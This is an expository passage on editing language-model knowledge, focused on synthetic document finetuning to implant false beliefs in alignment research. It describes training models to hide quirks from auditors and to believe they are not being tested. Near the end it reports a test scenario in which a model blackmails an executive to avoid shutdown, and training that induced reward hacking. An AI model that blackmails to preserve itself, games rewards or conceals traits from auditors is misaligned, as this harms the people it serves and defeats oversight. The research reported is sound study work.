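An edit does not always determine which related facts should change, as an example in RippleEdits shows. In the example, Prince gains a sibling, Carminowe, and Prince's mother should stay the same. But when Cohen and colleagues explain how they generate test questions, they give the rule that a person's mother is whoever the sibling's mother is, which would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's. Both outcomes are consistent with the edit, as is a third in which the two are half-siblings with different mothers.

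Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on artificial data so that they could calculate exactly how an edit should affect related facts. The data consisted of sentences about Wikidata entities with known dependencies, such as a link between where people studied and what they do for a living. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences gives the probability that each related fact should have after an edit. Suppose 80 percent of a school's graduates in the data are architects. After an edit that says someone studied there, the probability of "architect" should be close to 0.8 if nothing else is known about that person's job. An edited model can err by leaving the probability at an earlier value, such as 0.1, or by raising it to 1. The edited models' probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones.

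Benchmarks could reserve strict scoring for consequences that follow necessarily from the edit and a stated set of other facts, including aliases, reversed relations and chains of facts whose other links stay fixed. Consequences that are only probable need either a target probability or scoring that accepts "unknown" as an answer. RippleEdits counts "unknown" as a failure, and such answers made up 71 percent of the sampled failures when LLaMA was given the "Imagine that" prompt. Some of these answers may have been reasonable.

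The argument does not explain the poor results of weight edits on MQuAKE, because most of the chains there have one right answer once the contradictions are removed. It is a stronger objection to tests that use false facts, such as Pierre Curie's invented career in medicine. Hase and colleagues suggest using events from after a model's knowledge cutoff instead, since anyone can look up, for example, where Mexico's new president was born.

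## Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a developer describes a changed world at length and then trains a model on documents from that world. The description settles many questions that a bare edit leaves open. SDF resembles the rewriting methods used to teach a model the contents of a small source, but its main users are alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. They mostly use it to implant false claims. As shorthand, they say a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

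### From a claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure.

1. They prepare a "universe context", a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. For the false claim that they approved it, the account gives a margin of 52 to 48 percent, explains the result by high rural turnout, and describes the abortion ban that followed.
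2. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type. It writes the documents and finally criticizes and revises each one.
3. Software puts the same short tag in front of every document and adds an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. A rank-64 LoRA trains on the mixture with the next-token loss, which skips the tag. The starting point is a finished assistant.

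Each claim took 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens. Generating them cost about $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with another.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations, which it learns to do if thousands of training texts open with the Kansas vote. With the tag, the model can learn to mention the vote only after seeing it, and still learn the claim from the rest of the document.

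The documents' consistency with the universe context and direct statements of the claim mattered more than their realism. Citing famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to write them. Using more prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks. Varied text brought a similar improvement in the experiments with biographies and EntiGraph.

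Warnings in the documents did surprisingly little to prevent belief. Starting every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false reduced belief in only the most absurd claims. A longer warning that pointed out the false parts had the same limited effect. However, training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend the claim was true did prevent the belief. Ordinary updating may face a similar problem, since an article that quotes a false claim to refute it could still teach the claim.

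### Why alignment researchers implant false beliefs

One use of SDF is to test audits, in which investigators try to find out whether a model has hidden goals or habits. An audit is hard to grade unless someone knows the right answer. Slocum and colleagues describe how Marks and colleagues used SDF and reinforcement learning to give models particular quirks, and trained the models not to mention the quirks. Separate teams then tried to discover them.

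Implanting beliefs could also let researchers study how a model behaves in situations they cannot stage. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, give the example of a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test. If researchers could make it believe it was not being tested, they would learn more about how it behaves in normal use. Sutradhar and Roger also mention using implanted beliefs to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

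All of these purposes require the implanted belief to affect the model's behavior, not just its answers to questions about the belief. A model that answers "this is a real deployment" but acts as it would in a test is useless for the second purpose.

### Testing 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. They sorted the claims by how much each conflicts with the model's existing knowledge.

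| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

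The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to be as convincing as possible. In the behavioral tests, another model judged whether each answer fit the false account or the true one.

The first category is closest to ordinary updating, but it is a weak test of how well SDF teaches new facts. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and implanted claims that these events had not happened. Because the events were surprising, such claims were often plausible even to the unedited model.

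### Use in distant tasks

The first of the three measures of "belief depth" is whether a model applies the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests included programming a smart oven, answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimating bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how fast ovens wear out. SDF and prompting both did well on such tests, though less well on practical tasks involving egregious claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

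In one example, the implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices related by Fibonacci ratios. The researchers then asked the models to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model attributed the programs' growth to the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the claim but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which did not use the claim. The judge looks for specific details from the false account, so an answer can count as using the claim even if the claim hardly affects the number.

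This makes deep belief hard to separate from overuse. In separate tests, the researchers count it as a fault when a model brings up the implanted subject in a distantly related conversation, such as by citing a particular drug when asked how US regulators evaluate treatments for rare diseases. The tag and the web pages reduced such mentions without greatly weakening the belief, so overuse probably does not explain most of the result. But the final models still brought up the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

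### Resistance to challenge

The second measure is whether the belief survives doubt and argument. In one test, the system prompt included the words "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models answered that voters had defeated it. SDF models also usually kept their position through a four-turn debate with a model that pointed out contradictions.

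Implanted beliefs in egregiously false claims were less robust. The model trained on documents describing an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

More reasoning made little difference to the model's belief in implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. Across models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The researchers caution that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned.

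To check whether the SDF model was just playing a role, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. The pretending model scored well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its answers. When a false answer would have caused harm, it gave up subtle claims and false past events much more readily than the SDF model did. This is decent evidence against simple pretense, although a model could learn a role that it never drops.

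Retrieved text changed the model's beliefs much more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. A search result supporting the false account swayed the unedited model about as easily. An assistant with web search may therefore lose an implanted belief once it retrieves an accurate search result.

### Internal representation

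For the third measure, the researchers looked for signs in the model's vectors that it treats a claim as true. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is one layer's vector at the last token of a statement, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Slocum and colleagues fitted $w$ and $b$ on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied the probe to the implanted claims. An implant succeeds if the probe classifies the false claim as true and the original fact as false.

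Both SDF and prompting usually passed this test, except with the most egregious claims. Prompted beliefs often collapsed when challenged, so passing it is weak evidence that a belief will last.

In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts that the model already knew. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

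Failing this test does not prove disbelief, because the probe may respond to the style of the training documents. Those documents contained words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than web text, and one component of the probe seemed to respond to how normal something is. Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim, which would spoil an audit exercise.

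### How fair was the test of AlphaEdit?

SDF can use a whole universe context, but for AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues had to split each one into single-sentence claims. An isolated sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. Adding context before the subject affects the key that AlphaEdit reads at the subject's last token, so the edit may not carry over to other sentences. Writing more versions of each claim did not consistently help.

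Another likely difficulty is that many of the sentences concern the same subject and therefore have similar keys. A matrix returns only one value for a key. If a batch of edits asks for values $v_1,\dots,v_n$ at the same key $k$, the least-squares fit to those edits is their average:

$$Wk=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

This average need not express any of the claims well.

The implementation may also have hurt AlphaEdit's results. The published method changes the second feed-forward matrix in several layers, whereas Slocum and colleagues describe changing the first matrix in a single layer. Unless the description is mistaken, they tested a different method. Their results are good evidence that AlphaEdit, used this way, implants narratives poorly, but weaker evidence about how it handles a short update such as Mexico's new president. In other studies, though, AlphaEdit also did badly on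 the consequences of single facts.

### The answers that drop out

In the behavioral tests, the judge could also call an answer ambiguous, and the researchers then left it out. The reported rate is therefore

$$\text{belief rate}=\frac{F}{F+T}$$

where $F$ is the number of answers that fit the false account and $T$ the number that fit the true one. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers follow the false claim, 10 follow the truth and 60 show neither. The belief rate is 75 percent, although the model used the claim in only 30 percent of its answers.

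The effect varies between tests. For practical tasks, the judge was told to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt. For questions about consequences, an answer that omitted the false details normally counted as fitting the truth, so fewer answers should have dropped out. On direct questions about events after the cutoff, the unedited model declined to answer about half the time and the SDF model 20 percent of the time. The reported scores cover only the remaining answers, so comparisons between methods can rest on different sets of questions.

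### One model for any claim

SDF requires a new training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained a single model to believe whatever claim a developer places in a special tag in the system prompt. For each claim $f$ in the training set and each document $d$ that treats it as true, they minimized

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{(f,d)}\sum_t\log P_\theta\big(d_t\mid \mathrm{tag}(f),\,d_{<t}\big)$$

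The model's input includes the tagged claim, but the loss covers only the document's tokens $d_t$. After training on thousands of claims, the model should learn the general rule that text following a tagged claim comes from a world where the claim is true. The training mixture also included true claims in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. It also included ordinary instructions with an empty, missing or irrelevant tag.

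Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked for Apple's age, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date and answered 28 years, counting to 2023. When the original model's responses act on such a claim, they nearly always cite the prompt as its source. To calculate the belief rate, Sutradhar and Roger therefore count only responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the system prompt. They keep ambiguous answers in the denominator.

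On simple questions about claims that were not in the training set, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each further tenfold increase added about 0.1. Some of these figures may include answers that cite the prompt, since the paper elsewhere reports about 0.54 for 100 facts excluding such answers.

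The test claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, the rate was about 0.16 with 100 training facts and 0.6 with 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 percent of the claims, but mostly by openly following the tag as it would an instruction. The rate at which it acted on claims without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2.

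Belief was weaker when the user pushed back. The user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The model trained with tags asserted the claim and kept to it through both challenges in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model given the same tag. Models trained on a single claim with ordinary SDF did better.

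### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. A response earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim and never named the tag or the system prompt as the source, even in the written reasoning. Their belief rate is defined in almost the same way. A model could earn the reward by believing the claim more deeply or by no longer saying where it came from, and the belief rate cannot distinguish the two.

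This went badly in one discarded run at a higher learning rate, where the model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning and its belief rate reached 1.0. In the final version, the model held its position under push-back in 55 percent of conversations, up from 47 percent. The reward did not directly target push-back, so this modest gain is probably a better guide to the change in belief than the belief rate.

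Sutradhar and Roger therefore also examined the model's vectors with a "Jacobian lens", which translates a middle-layer vector into the words it points toward. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The model trained with tags averaged 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones.

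The trained model thus shows no sign of registering a tagged claim as false. But the result would look the same if the model had learned to stop checking anything inside the tag. Training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Before reinforcement learning, a claim's count did not predict whether the model would defend it under push-back (correlation 0.03; 95 percent interval, −0.20 to 0.26). Afterward, the correlation was −0.37, so the lens does measure something relevant in that version of the model.

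### A blurred line between real and invented things

Training on confident documents about things that don't exist can affect how a model treats other invented things. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a real-or-fictional test by Nutter and colleagues. It asks whether an entity $e$ is real or fictional, begins the answer with "It is", and reads the probabilities of the next word:

$$p(e)=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

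The "separation" is the average of $p(e)$ over 24 real entities minus the average over 24 fictional ones. The table shows results for names the researchers made up, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", each paired with a real entity of the same kind.

| Model | Average $p(e)$, real | Average $p(e)$, invented | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
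| SDF on one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| One model trained with tags | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

After SDF on a single false claim, the models assigned a probability of about one in three that a made-up name was real. They remained confident about real things and did much better with famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where separation was 0.925. Three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no clear decline, and the locality questions in editing benchmarks would also miss the damage because they cover real entities. The model trained with tags may have an unfair advantage because its training included ordinary instructions answered by the original model, while the paper describes no such addition for the single-claim models.

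Such side effects matter when researchers want to study how the original model would behave if it held a belief, because the training can change the behavior being studied. Sutradhar and Roger tested a scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive will shut it down and is having an affair. Qwen3.6-27B used the affair to blackmail the executive in 121 of 240 runs before training with tags and reinforcement learning, and in 33 of 240 afterward.

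Stating in the tag that the mailbox was real did not clearly change the blackmail rate. The trained model rarely suspected a test even without this statement, so there was little suspicion to remove. Sutradhar and Roger regard these audit experiments as preliminary and do not claim that the model believed such statements about its own situation.

### Documents about how a model should behave

Synthetic documents can also describe the model itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored but did not demonstrate it. The models then did this more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

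*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, May 2026) describes using SDF to improve Claude's behavior. The documents agree with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Anthropic combined SDF with fine-tuning on good responses to difficult questions and reinforcement learning in varied settings. Each step helped reduce misbehavior in test scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave and were unlike the training examples. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Pretraining for both ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario and related tests, so the models could not have learned about those tests from their pretraining data.

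Unlike the story about Kansas, these documents can be made true by training. A document that describes Claude as honest becomes more accurate if the model learns to act that way. However, Anthropic's results concern behavior, and a model could behave better without passing any of the tests of belief depth. Model Spec Midtraining, related work by Anthropic from the same month, trained models to understand the specification for their behavior, which improved how they generalized from later alignment training.
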